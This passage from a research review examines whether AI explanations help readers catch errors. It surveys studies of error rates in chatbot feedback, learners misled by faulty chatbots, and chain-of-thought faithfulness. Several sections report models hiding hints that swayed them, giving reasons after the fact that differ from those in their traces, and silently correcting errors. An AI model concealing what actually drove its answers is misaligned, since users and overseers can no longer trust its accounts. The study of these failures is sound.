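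Six experts examined the explanations that the program had accepted for 50 statements it judged correctly and 50 it judged wrongly. For the wrong judgments, they rated 42% of the explanations fully factual and 23% fully helpful, meaning the explanations explicitly led to the right answer. A set of explanations got the top rating only if every statement in it deserved that rating.

The 23% may still overstate what readers could recover, because the experts had to know the right answer to judge whether an explanation led to it. The items were also true-or-false statements, so a reader who knew that the program was wrong could have worked out the right answer without an explanation. Jung and colleagues note that many of these cases had no clear-cut answer. Some explanations gave good reasons for the program's supposedly wrong answer. This helps account for true explanations of wrong answers,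 though it is less clear why such explanations would lead to the official answer.

Maieutic prompting shows that unreliable explanations can contain useful information. On one set of statements, GPT-3 was right 54.1% of the time when it answered directly, 59.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 69.5% with maieutic prompting. But the method used a program that could compare up to 18 explanations of each statement, while a reader usually has one.

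Latcinnik and Berant's results are more discouraging, because the explanation was usually bad when their system as a whole failed. The system had a second program for choosing answers, which also saw the question. The researchers rated how reasonable the model's explanations were, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.94 when both programs chose the right answer and 0.21 when both chose a wrong one.

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how explanations changed people's answers. People answered a question, read an explanation by GPT-3 or one of two smaller models, and answered again. They went from a wrong answer to a right one on 17.8% of yes-or-no questions and 15.3% of multiple-choice science questions. Some might have corrected themselves on a second try without an explanation.

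Whether the model itself had been right made almost no difference to these results. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association was 0.036 for the yes-or-no questions and 0.022 for the science questions. This suggests that explanations of wrong answers helped people nearly as often as explanations of right ones, but it is weak evidence because the measure does not show how often people recovered the right answer when the model had missed it.

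An explanation can help readers reach the right answer even when it contains a false statement. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. According to the explanation, the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. The first date is wrong by more than two centuries, but people who had first answered "no" changed their answer to "yes", which is correct.

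### When the steps and the answer disagree

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine mismatches between newer models' reasoning and their final answers, but none tests whether people can recover the right answer. The clearest mismatches come from logic puzzles. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models rules for combining the values "true" and "false", some with invented names. The rule BLIF, for example, gives "true" only if the first value is true and the second is false. The models had to apply such rules up to ten times in a row.

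Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, got 31 of 450 seven-step problems wrong. In all 31, its steps correctly arrived at "true", but it then answered "false". The same kind of mismatch accounted for 17 of its 19 errors on puzzles that mixed several rules.

The researchers showed the 31 traces to Claude and GPT-4o in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30, but they were asked specifically about the last step. A person reading the whole trace might miss the mismatch between that step and the stated answer, as many people missed the contradictions in Theta's explanations. Each puzzle also had only two possible answers, so anyone who knew the stated answer was wrong could infer the right one, and the steps were useful mainly for exposing the error.

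The failure is also rather narrow. Claude made few such errors by eight steps, and GPT-4o made hardly any errors at seven. When the researchers told Claude to look up every step in the table that defined the rule, it made no errors in 300 problems, compared with 34 without the instruction. Rao and colleagues consider the mismatch a structural property of how the model generates text. But when they reran the 31 problems at the least random setting, only 46% produced the same mismatch, so asking again would often have avoided it.

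Other wrong answers in the same experiment included no steps from which a reader could recover the right one. Llama 3.1 did badly on long puzzles with one of the invented rules, and its wrong answers there were only about two tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) uses the term "unfaithful conclusion" for an answer that does not follow the model's reasoning trace. Its simplest example is a model that correctly derives x = 5 and then concludes that x = 7. The term also covers conclusions that leave out part of the reasoning. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many candidate solutions to a number puzzle but recalled only a few when asked to summarize them. A reader who saw only such a summary could miss the right answer even if the trace contained it.

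A trace can also contain the right answer even when the model goes on to give a wrong one. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave three reasoning models correct solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The models sometimes disregarded the solutions and kept reasoning, often until they reached a wrong conclusion. Because the researchers supplied the solutions, the experiment does not show how often models find the right answer on their own and abandon it.

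Even when the right answer appears in the explanation, the reader has to recognize it among the others. If a trace considers four answers, including the right one, and settles on a wrong one, a reader who rejects that answer still has three to choose from. A blind guess among them succeeds one time in three, the same as on a four-option question with one wrong option ruled out. Always trusting the steps over the stated answer isn't safe either, since models sometimes reach right answers by invalid steps.

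A model's text may rarely contradict its internal answer openly. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined about 168,000 steps at which a model's text did not match an internal signal of its answer. Usually the model had already settled on an answer and kept writing plausible steps, without contradicting the signal outright. The rate of this pattern ranged from 37% to 75%, depending on the model. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed how often the final answer was right. If a model settles on a wrong answer early, the steps that follow will probably support it, so a reader is unlikely to find a better answer in them.

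*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X sometimes answered "yes" both times, with a seemingly coherent argument for each. The rate of inconsistent pairs, counting "no" to both as well, reached 13% for one production model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. A reader who sees only one of the arguments can't tell that the model also argued for a contradictory answer. Someone who asks both questions and gets "yes" twice knows that at least one answer is wrong, but needs other evidence to find out which.

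## Mistaken ideas that an explanation adds

A reader who cannot work out the right answer from an explanation may still learn something false from it. For example, the explanation of the drive to a town at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h gave a wrong method for finding average speeds.

The wrong answer itself doesn't count as an added error, since the reader would have seen it without the explanation. An explanation of this drive could add errors of four kinds:

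- **A wrong fact:** "The road is 100 km long," when it is 120 km long.
- **A slip in calculation:** "(60 + 40)/2 = 55."
- **An invalid inference:** "The drive back took longer, so the road back must be longer."
- **A conceptual error:** "The average speed of a trip is always the average of the speeds on its parts."

Someone who believes the wrong length or sum is mistaken about one drive, but a conceptual error will mislead them on other questions too. An invalid inference may be a single careless step or the result of a conceptual error, and one example is often not enough to tell which.

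The wrong answer to the original question was 50 km/h, which is 2 km/h too high, so a reader who remembers just the answer is only slightly wrong. But a reader who learns the rule of averaging the two speeds may apply it to a cyclist who climbs a hill at 10 km/h and rides down the same road at 40 km/h. The rule gives an average speed of 25 km/h, but the right answer is 16 km/h.

The same rule can also appear in the explanation of a right answer. A driver who spends one hour at 60 km/h and one hour at 40 km/h covers 100 km in two hours, so the average is 50 km/h. A reader who checks this answer will find it correct and may then trust the rule more. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, describes the same problem in students' work, where a flawed procedure can happen to give the right answer and leave the student's misconception in place.

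### Feedback on a statistics exam

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, looked for errors in feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students at the University of Munich. The students took a 38-exercise mock exam in introductory statistics and received 2,389 pieces of feedback. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the error rates they found are a poor guide to current models.

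GPT-4 received each question, the student's answer, the scoring guidelines and the official solution, so it only had to explain the right answer.

One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all the feedback and marked anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. A second researcher checked the marked items. They found that 167 items (7%) contained at least one error. They defined errors broadly, including mistranslated words, but nobody rechecked the items that the first researcher had passed, so some errors may have been missed.

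The students who most needed an explanation were apparently the most likely to get a faulty one. Errors were about four times as common when the student had answered wrongly (137 of roughly 1,240 items, or 11%) as when the student had answered correctly (30 of roughly 1,150, or 2.6%). In the four exercises the researchers analysed in detail, students with no points also received explanations of the underlying concepts more often than students with full points.

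The most common errors were as follows.

| Error in the feedback | Items |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong table of data | 34 |
| Treated a yes-or-no variable as a number of children | 30 |
| Showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained another | 14 |
| Rejected a correct answer because of its units | 10 |
| Confused ordinal and nominal variables | 8 |
| Implied that Spearman correlation is only for continuous variables | 6 |

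The other 65 items were a mixture. In a question about owners of cats and dogs, for instance, GPT-4 invented birds and fish.

Confusing ordinal and nominal variables is a clear conceptual error. A nominal variable sorts things into categories without an order, such as eye colour. An ordinal variable has ordered categories, such as ratings from "poor" to "excellent". The median is the middle value once the data are in order, so ordinal data can have one but nominal data cannot. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that the median works for either kind of data as long as the data can be ordered. That condition rules out nominal data, but a beginner could easily conclude that eye colours have a median. A student who learns to treat an ordinal variable as nominal will make the opposite mistake and avoid the median where it is suitable, and either mistake will cause trouble well beyond this exam.

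GPT-4 made a conceptual error about a yes-or-no variable but still gave the right answer. Students had to predict how much a household spends on its summer holiday. The variable for children was 1 if the household had any and 0 if it had none, but GPT-4 entered 2, for two children. The sum it wrote out comes to about €879, but it gave the result as €945.36, which is the correct result using 1. GPT-4 presumably copied this figure from the official solution. A student who compared only the final result with the official solution would have missed the error.

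Herklotz and colleagues did not count conceptual errors separately. Among the common errors, the confusions about ordinal variables and Spearman correlation are clearly conceptual, and they account for 14 items, or 0.6% of all feedback. If the errors about the yes-or-no variable and the mismatched formula are also counted as conceptual, the total rises to 58 items, or 2.4%.

The researchers distinguish errors that students should notice quickly from convincing explanations that "silently" introduce a wrong concept. A student who enters 0.30 euros and is told that the answer is 30 cents will probably see that the feedback is wrong, though an unsure student may start to doubt a correct answer. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, treats the reverse case, where the chatbot confirms a student's mistake such as 7 × 8 = 54, as a separate failure. Confirming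 a mistake adds no new error, but it can strengthen the existing one.

Herklotz and colleagues judged for themselves which errors students would notice, without asking students to find errors or testing what they had learned. Of the students who answered a survey about the feedback, 93% found it useful. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) gives their distinction some support, since the errors students reported were often easy to check, such as invented references, or in subjects they knew well. But students cannot report errors they never noticed, so such reports cannot show how many they missed.

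Newer systems may add far fewer errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes an audit of all 3,617 messages that LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, drafted during a trial in British classrooms. The audit found five factual errors, or 0.1%. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, because counting factual errors is much narrower than counting everything that might confuse a beginner.

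### ChatGPT's programming answers in 2023

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and unusually detailed count of ChatGPT's errors. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Models have since improved so much at programming that the error rates are out of date, but the error categories and programmers' reactions to the errors are still of interest.

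The researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted answers on Stack Overflow, official documentation and tutorials as references. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. Of the incorrect answers, 54% contained conceptual errors, 36% factual errors, 28% errors in code and 12% errors in terminology. (Some answers contained more than one kind.)

Kabir and colleagues use "conceptual error" for a failure to understand the question, so the 54% does not mean that over half of the incorrect answers taught a mistaken idea. For example, a user asked how to use public and private access modifiers, which control what other parts of a program can reach. ChatGPT described the benefits of encapsulation, the general practice of hiding a program's inner workings. Everything in such an answer could be true. Some of the errors they classify as factual, such as a false claim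 about what a library function does, would mislead a programmer repeatedly.

Of the errors in code, 48% were in the logic and 39% in the use of functions and libraries, while only 2% were in the syntax. A computer rejects bad syntax immediately, but a programmer might not discover the other errors until later.

In a smaller study, 12 programmers, mostly students, judged answers to some of the questions. They could search the web and run the code, and they saw a human answer to each question, but they still overlooked 39% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers. Seven said that the logical, insightful explanations and readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer.

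This figure covers errors of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether programmers overlooked conceptual errors more often than other errors. Kabir and colleagues also don't report how often the programmers rejected correct answers, which makes it impossible to calculate how well they told correct answers from wrong ones.

### Learning from a chatbot that makes mistakes

Students are in a worse position than these programmers, because they go to a chatbot to learn what they would need to know to catch its mistakes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Each chatbot answer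 had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. Participants whose chatbot made errors solved 25–30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

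The reporting rate is far below the detection rates for most planted errors in the earlier experiments, where researchers asked people directly whether a short explanation contained an error. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the learners' poor results on the practice problems suggest that most did not notice.

These results come from practice problems, not a later test. Someone who copies a wrong formula into a practice problem will get it wrong even if they forget the formula the next day. Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and learners' confidence in their own ability, but the practice scores can't show how long the harm lasted. The study was also quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the gap, though 30 points or more is a lot for such differences to explain.

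Learners who knew less about the subject beforehand had larger drops. One reason may be that some looked things up only when the chatbot contradicted what they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner may know nothing that contradicts the error, or may already believe it.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) then tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. The mixed effects are unsurprising, since learners can't use a warning attached to every answer to decide which answers to doubt.

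### When an error helps people learn

Herklotz and colleagues suggest that students might learn more if they confidently notice an error and spend more time on the question because of it. An experiment by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, offers some evidence for this. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve mathematics problems. One group received feedback from a language model that was always accurate, another received feedback that was wrong half of the time, a third received feedback that was always wrong, and the last received none. Everyone answered the same test questions before and after the problems.

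Learners given only wrong feedback improved more than learners given none, as did learners given only accurate feedback. Those given only wrong feedback were also more confused and spent more time on the problems than those given none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the material.

However, learners whose feedback was wrong half of the time showed no significant improvement. Ordinary chatbots resemble this case more than the one in which feedback was always wrong. Perhaps people become wary only when errors are constant. The difference could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 63 people.

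Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing inaccurate feedback, but prior knowledge did not detectably change the effect of the feedback on learning. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found larger drops among beginners. The two experiments are hard to compare because one measured improvement on a test and the other performance on practice problems while the faulty chatbot was available.

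The kind of error probably matters too. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people practised high-school mathematics with different kinds of help and then solved similar problems on their own. Those who read explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than people who read correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer.

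This is what we would expect if a calculation error leaves a sound method intact. Kumar and colleagues conclude only that some types of error may be less harmful than people had thought. Their result gives little reason to think this is true of a mistaken rule.

In another of their experiments, language-model explanations helped most when people had tried the problem themselves first. Trying first might also help learners with faulty explanations, because it gives them something to compare the explanations with. In the press release, Li similarly suggests that students use chatbots later in a course, after they have learned the basics.

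Correcting an error can be instructive when someone guides the learner. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a language model tutored some learners by asking follow-up questions when they made mistakes, while others received only explanations. The tutored learners reached the correct answer after 64% of their 206 errors. On a later test, they scored 9 points higher than the others on the skills they had practised, a barely statistically significant difference, and no higher on a related skill that the session had not covered. But these were the learners' own errors, and the tutor pointed them out. A reader with a faulty explanation has to notice the error before finding out what is right, and Li and colleagues' participants seldom reported the error.

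### How to count added errors

The best way to count errors is claim by claim. Herklotz and colleagues counted pieces of feedback with at least one error, so feedback with five errors counts the same as feedback with one. Kabir and colleagues labelled individual sentences, which is more precise but took about 216 hours of work, or 25 minutes per answer. They also had to revise their definitions repeatedly before two of them agreed well enough, with agreement rising from 0.45 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A wrong number carried through later steps should count as one error, or long explanations will look worse than they are.

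Each claim needs checking against an expert reference, but a claim can differ from the reference and still be right. Kabir and colleagues found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers differed from the accepted human answer although only 52% contained errors, so at least 26% differed without being wrong. A language model could do this checking faster, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they have the correct solution.

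Researchers should report the results separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and conceptual errors occur in 4% of the explanations of right answers and 20% of the explanations of wrong ones. That makes 36 faulty explanations of right answers and 20 of wrong ones. The rate is five times as high for wrong answers, but most of the faulty explanations accompany right answers, so a reader won't discover them by checking the answer.

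Even a careful count misses some mistaken ideas. For the driver who spends an hour at each speed, a model might write, "The average of 60 and 40 is 50, so the average speed is 50 km/h." Both numbers are correct and no sentence states a false rule, but a reader may still learn to average speeds in every case.

To find out whether an explanation spreads a mistaken idea, researchers can give a new question, such as the one about the cyclist, to people who read the explanation and to people who saw only the answer to the first question. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second answer 25 km/h, the explanation has spread the mistaken idea to about 15% of its readers. Without the second group, researchers would attribute all 40% to the explanation, although many people average speeds without a model's help.

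## Whether a faithful explanation makes errors easier to catch

A faithful explanation can mislead readers. If a model got the 50 km/h answer by averaging 60 and 40, an explanation that describes this averaging is faithful, but it teaches readers a wrong rule. It could still be more useful than an invented explanation if it made the error easier to catch.

### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

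The usual test of whether an explanation is faithful is to change part of the question and see whether the answer changes with it. Suppose the driver goes out at 80 km/h instead of 60 and still returns at 40. The correct average is now about 53 km/h, but a model that averages the two speeds will answer 60. If the model answers 60, its behaviour fits its explanation that it averaged the speeds.

Suppose instead that the user adds, "I think it's 50." If the model answers 50 with this remark and 48 without it, the remark influenced the answer. An explanation that mentions only the two speeds leaves out the deciding factor.

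Researchers can also edit the reasoning trace by changing a number or cutting the trace short, then let the model continue and see whether the answer follows the edit. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the trace influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

These tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful but can't prove that one is faithful, because a model may pass every test and still depend on something nobody thought to change.

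The three reader tests (whether an explanation exposes the error, lets the reader recover the right answer, or adds errors) cannot establish faithfulness. Two models could give the answer 50 km/h with identical explanations, though one averaged the speeds and the other copied the user's guess. Readers would do equally well on all three tests with either model because the text is the same, even though only one model's explanation is faithful.

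### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues established this line of research in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young describes it, they pushed models towards a particular answer by adding features to the questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion. These features influenced the answers but did not appear in the models' reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

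Young then gave 498 questions to 12 models that anyone can download, using hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed this answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model chose the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The five hints that added text to the question were influential 10,276 times.

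Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that R1 may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

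The measured rate of acknowledgement depends on the method of judging. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgements in 53.9% of the traces, while a method that began with a keyword search found them in 97.3%. A trace can contain a mention of the professor without any acknowledgement that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

Some answers may also have changed by chance. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the first position. Answers switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If 3% of answers would have switched anyway, then 186 of the 650 switches attributed to the "earlier conversation" hint were not due to it. Leaving them out would raise the acknowledgement rate for that hint, the lowest of the five, from 35.5% to about 50%.

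Someone who reads only the final answer may miss an acknowledgement of the hint that appears in the trace. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

All the hinted answers were wrong, so disclosing the hint could have helped a reader doubt them. An answer that rests on a stolen answer key looks suspicious, but a reader might see a Stanford professor's opinion as an excellent reason to believe an answer. Young's study had no human readers, so it cannot show how they would react.

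### Comparing what mattered with what the explanation mentions

A hint test checks one factor at a time. Matton's method covers all the main facts in a question, which the study calls concepts. Another language model rewrites the question to change or remove one concept at a time, and the method then compares two numbers for each concept:

- **The causal effect** is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes.
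- **The implied effect** is how often the model's explanations indicate that the concept influenced the answer.

Formally, the causal effect of concept C in question x is

CE(x, C) = average over changed questions x′ of D[P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Faithfulness is the correlation between the causal and implied effects across all the concepts in the question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

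One question describes two men volunteering at a bake sale. One has a low income and asks for help with measurements, and the other is rich and double-checks the oven. The question is which of them is generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-3.5.

| Concept | Causal effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 |
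| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.71 (Matton's own estimate, which also draws on the other questions, is 0.72). This is fairly high, given that the explanations almost never mention the men's wealth, the second most influential concept. A reader who sees only the score could miss the most important omission, so Matton recommends looking at which concepts the explanations leave out.

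On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-4o on the medical questions runs from 0.05 to 0.65.

In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, so a doctor might have checked those, even though they hardly affected the answer.

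### Reasons planted in the trace

In these experiments, the influence came from the question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the influence in the model's reasoning trace instead. They asked three models for 50 lists, each with an item that the models nearly always included. For example, the models nearly always included Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

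The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving the item out, as if the model had written it. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

| Model | Item still listed (plausible reason) | Item still listed (extreme reason) | Reason disclosed (plausible) | Reason disclosed (extreme) |
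|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Without a planted reason, the models included the item more than 99% of the time, so the trace influenced the answers. When asked about the omission, the models often gave unrelated reasons, such as covering a variety of fields.

The disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing from the list, but they report 30,000 answers, one for every list with a planted reason. If the rates include lists that still contained the item, R1's rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% among the lists that omitted it. Its rate for extreme reasons would still be only about 7%.

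A reader of the trace would have seen the planted reason immediately, but asking the model "why?" would usually have produced a different one. This is a good reason to read the trace rather than ask for an explanation afterwards. But there is no correct list of the greatest scientists, so the experiment does not show whether the trace would have helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

### Silent correction

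A trace can also contain an error that doesn't affect the answer. In silent correction, for example, a model makes an error but then continues as if it hadn't, without mentioning the error.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied this with school mathematics problems. They took a model's sound solution, changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In one problem, a 10-acre farm grows 5 tons of grapes per acre, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. The researchers changed the 5 in the solution to a 7. The model continued with 10 × 5 = 50 tons and reached the right answer, 100 barrels, without mentioning the 7.

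When Yee and colleagues changed the result of a calculation, GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 74–79% of cases, depending on the set of problems, and Claude 3 Opus in 62–70%. They called a recovery faithful if the text accounted for it, even if the model only redid the calculation without mentioning the error. Faithful recoveries made up 51–68% of all cases for GPT-4 but only 2–4% for Claude. Because some of these recoveries didn't mention the error, silent correction was more common than the figures suggest. When the researchers told Claude to notice and fix any mistakes, its rate of faithful recovery rose to 12–17%.

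These are old models, and the researchers planted the errors. They also examined 74 faulty GPT-4 solutions with no planted errors. Seven contained calculation errors like the planted ones, and another six skipped steps in a way that resembled the unfaithful recoveries. This suggests that similar behaviour occurs naturally, but it doesn't establish how often.

Silent correction makes answers more accurate but can mislead a reader who checks the steps. That reader would find the 7 in the grape solution and might reject the right answer. If a model's own slips were like the ones planted in Claude's traces, about two thirds would be followed by right answers, so a reader who rejected the answer after every slip would usually be wrong.

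At 7 tons per acre, the farm would make 140 barrels, so the answer of 100 did not come from the 7. A better response is to keep using the wrong number, as the model did in another problem, where someone eats 60 yogurts in a month, sold at four for $5.00. The researchers changed the number of sets of four from 15 to 16, which the model extended to 16.5, and the model then gave a total of $82.50. This answer follows from the wrong number, and it differs from the correct total of $75.

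Sometimes a model corrects only part of an error. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123, and GPT-4 calculated $173 for Daisy. In the final sum, it used $125 for Samantha but kept Daisy's $173, which gave $398 instead of $400. A reader who notices that Samantha has two different amounts has good reason to doubt the answer, but making the sum consistent by using $123 gives $396, which is also wrong.

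### Four combinations of faithfulness and visible error

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* gives examples of unfaithful explanations that occur without hints or edits. Asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no", with the explanation that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

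In other cases, models gave different release dates for the same film depending on the order of the question, and each date supported the model's answer. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards "yes" or "no" that the model then justifies. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls, but consider this less likely.

With these examples, all four combinations are possible.

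| Explanation | Error | Example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Visible | The model divides 60 yogurts by 4, gets 16.5 and uses that number for the total. | Redo the division. |
| Faithful | Hidden | The model averages 60 and 40 km/h and reports that it did. | Nothing, if the reader also believes that this is how to find an average speed. |
| Unfaithful | Visible | The model denies that the salt flat is south of the river because they are on different continents. | Notice that being on different continents doesn't settle which is further south. |
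| Unfaithful | Hidden | The model gives a film a false release date that fits its answer. | Nothing, without looking up the date. |

### Does faithfulness help a reader catch errors?

The argument that a faithful explanation makes errors easier to catch seems simple. Such an explanation shows how the model reached its answer, so if the answer is wrong, the explanation must contain the mistake, and a reader can find it there.

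A faithful explanation is certain to contain the model's mistake only if it gives every step, and an explanation can be faithful while listing only the main factors. Suppose a model's explanation lists the patient's pulse and blood pressure as the reasons for its diagnosis. Both readings may be accurate, and both may have determined the diagnosis. If the mistake was that the model gave them too much weight, no sentence in the explanation would be false, and the explanation could still get a perfect score on Matton's measure.

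The reader must also recognize the mistake, and faithfulness does not help with that. A reader who wrongly averages speeds will approve of a model that does the same. Many people accepted Theta's wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself.

Faithfulness helps most after the reader has found a mistake, and doesn't necessarily make mistakes easier to notice. If the explanation is faithful, the answer depended on the faulty step, so the mistake is strong evidence against the answer. In an unfaithful explanation, the mistake may be irrelevant, as in the grape solution.

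An explanation can also expose an error without being faithful. For example, Gemini's argument about continents helps a reader reject its answer even if a bias towards "no" produced that answer.

### Is it pointless to check unfaithful reasons?

Yee and colleagues conclude that examining a model's reasoning is not enough to verify its answer. A stronger view is that checking the stated reasons is pointless if they did not produce the answer. In an example from Matton that supports this view, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time.

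The explanations never mentioned gender. One cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, and another, given after the genders were swapped, suggested that the older candidate had more experience. A reader could check the first claim against the question and find the second reasonable, but would learn nothing about the preference for women. The reader would learn much more by asking the question again with the genders swapped.

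A valid argument supports its conclusion regardless of how the model reached that conclusion, as a clear path does in Fok and Weld's maze. If a model guesses that 60 yogurts make 15 sets of four and then writes 4 × 15 = 60, the multiplication still shows that the answer is correct.

Each view is right about a different kind of explanation. If the conclusion follows from the stated reasons and the reader can check them all, it doesn't matter whether those reasons produced the answer. In the nursing explanations, the conclusion doesn't follow, because good problem-solving skills don't establish that someone is the better candidate, and the same facts could support the other choice. A reader who accepts the recommendation relies on the model's judgment, and therefore needs to know what influenced it.

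Faithfulness also matters to someone who wants to predict how the model will answer the next question. A correct proof shows that this answer is right, but not that the model has a reliable method.

### Can readers recognize unfaithful explanations?

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. Some of the assistant's suggestions came with an ordinary explanation, and others with one that the researchers had told the model to make false. When people rated each response separately, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the types of response.

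When people ranked responses side by side, they trusted those with deliberately false explanations less. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can identify misleading explanations when they have something to compare them with, but are poor at it otherwise. Chatbot users normally see one response at a time and so have nothing to compare it with.

However, people may have noticed that the false explanations were strange without realizing they were unfaithful. A model told to give a false reason may well give an unconvincing one. The researchers also didn't test whether the ordinary explanations were faithful, so the experiment compared explanations that were meant to be false with ones that may or may not have been faithful.

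Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tried to make unfaithful explanations sound plausible. They asked 80 people to judge whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

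Both groups switched to the AI's prediction in about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Seven people given explanations switched at least once, compared with 10 who weren't given them. People given explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI but were more doubtful that it could predict the next winner. None of these differences was statistically significant.

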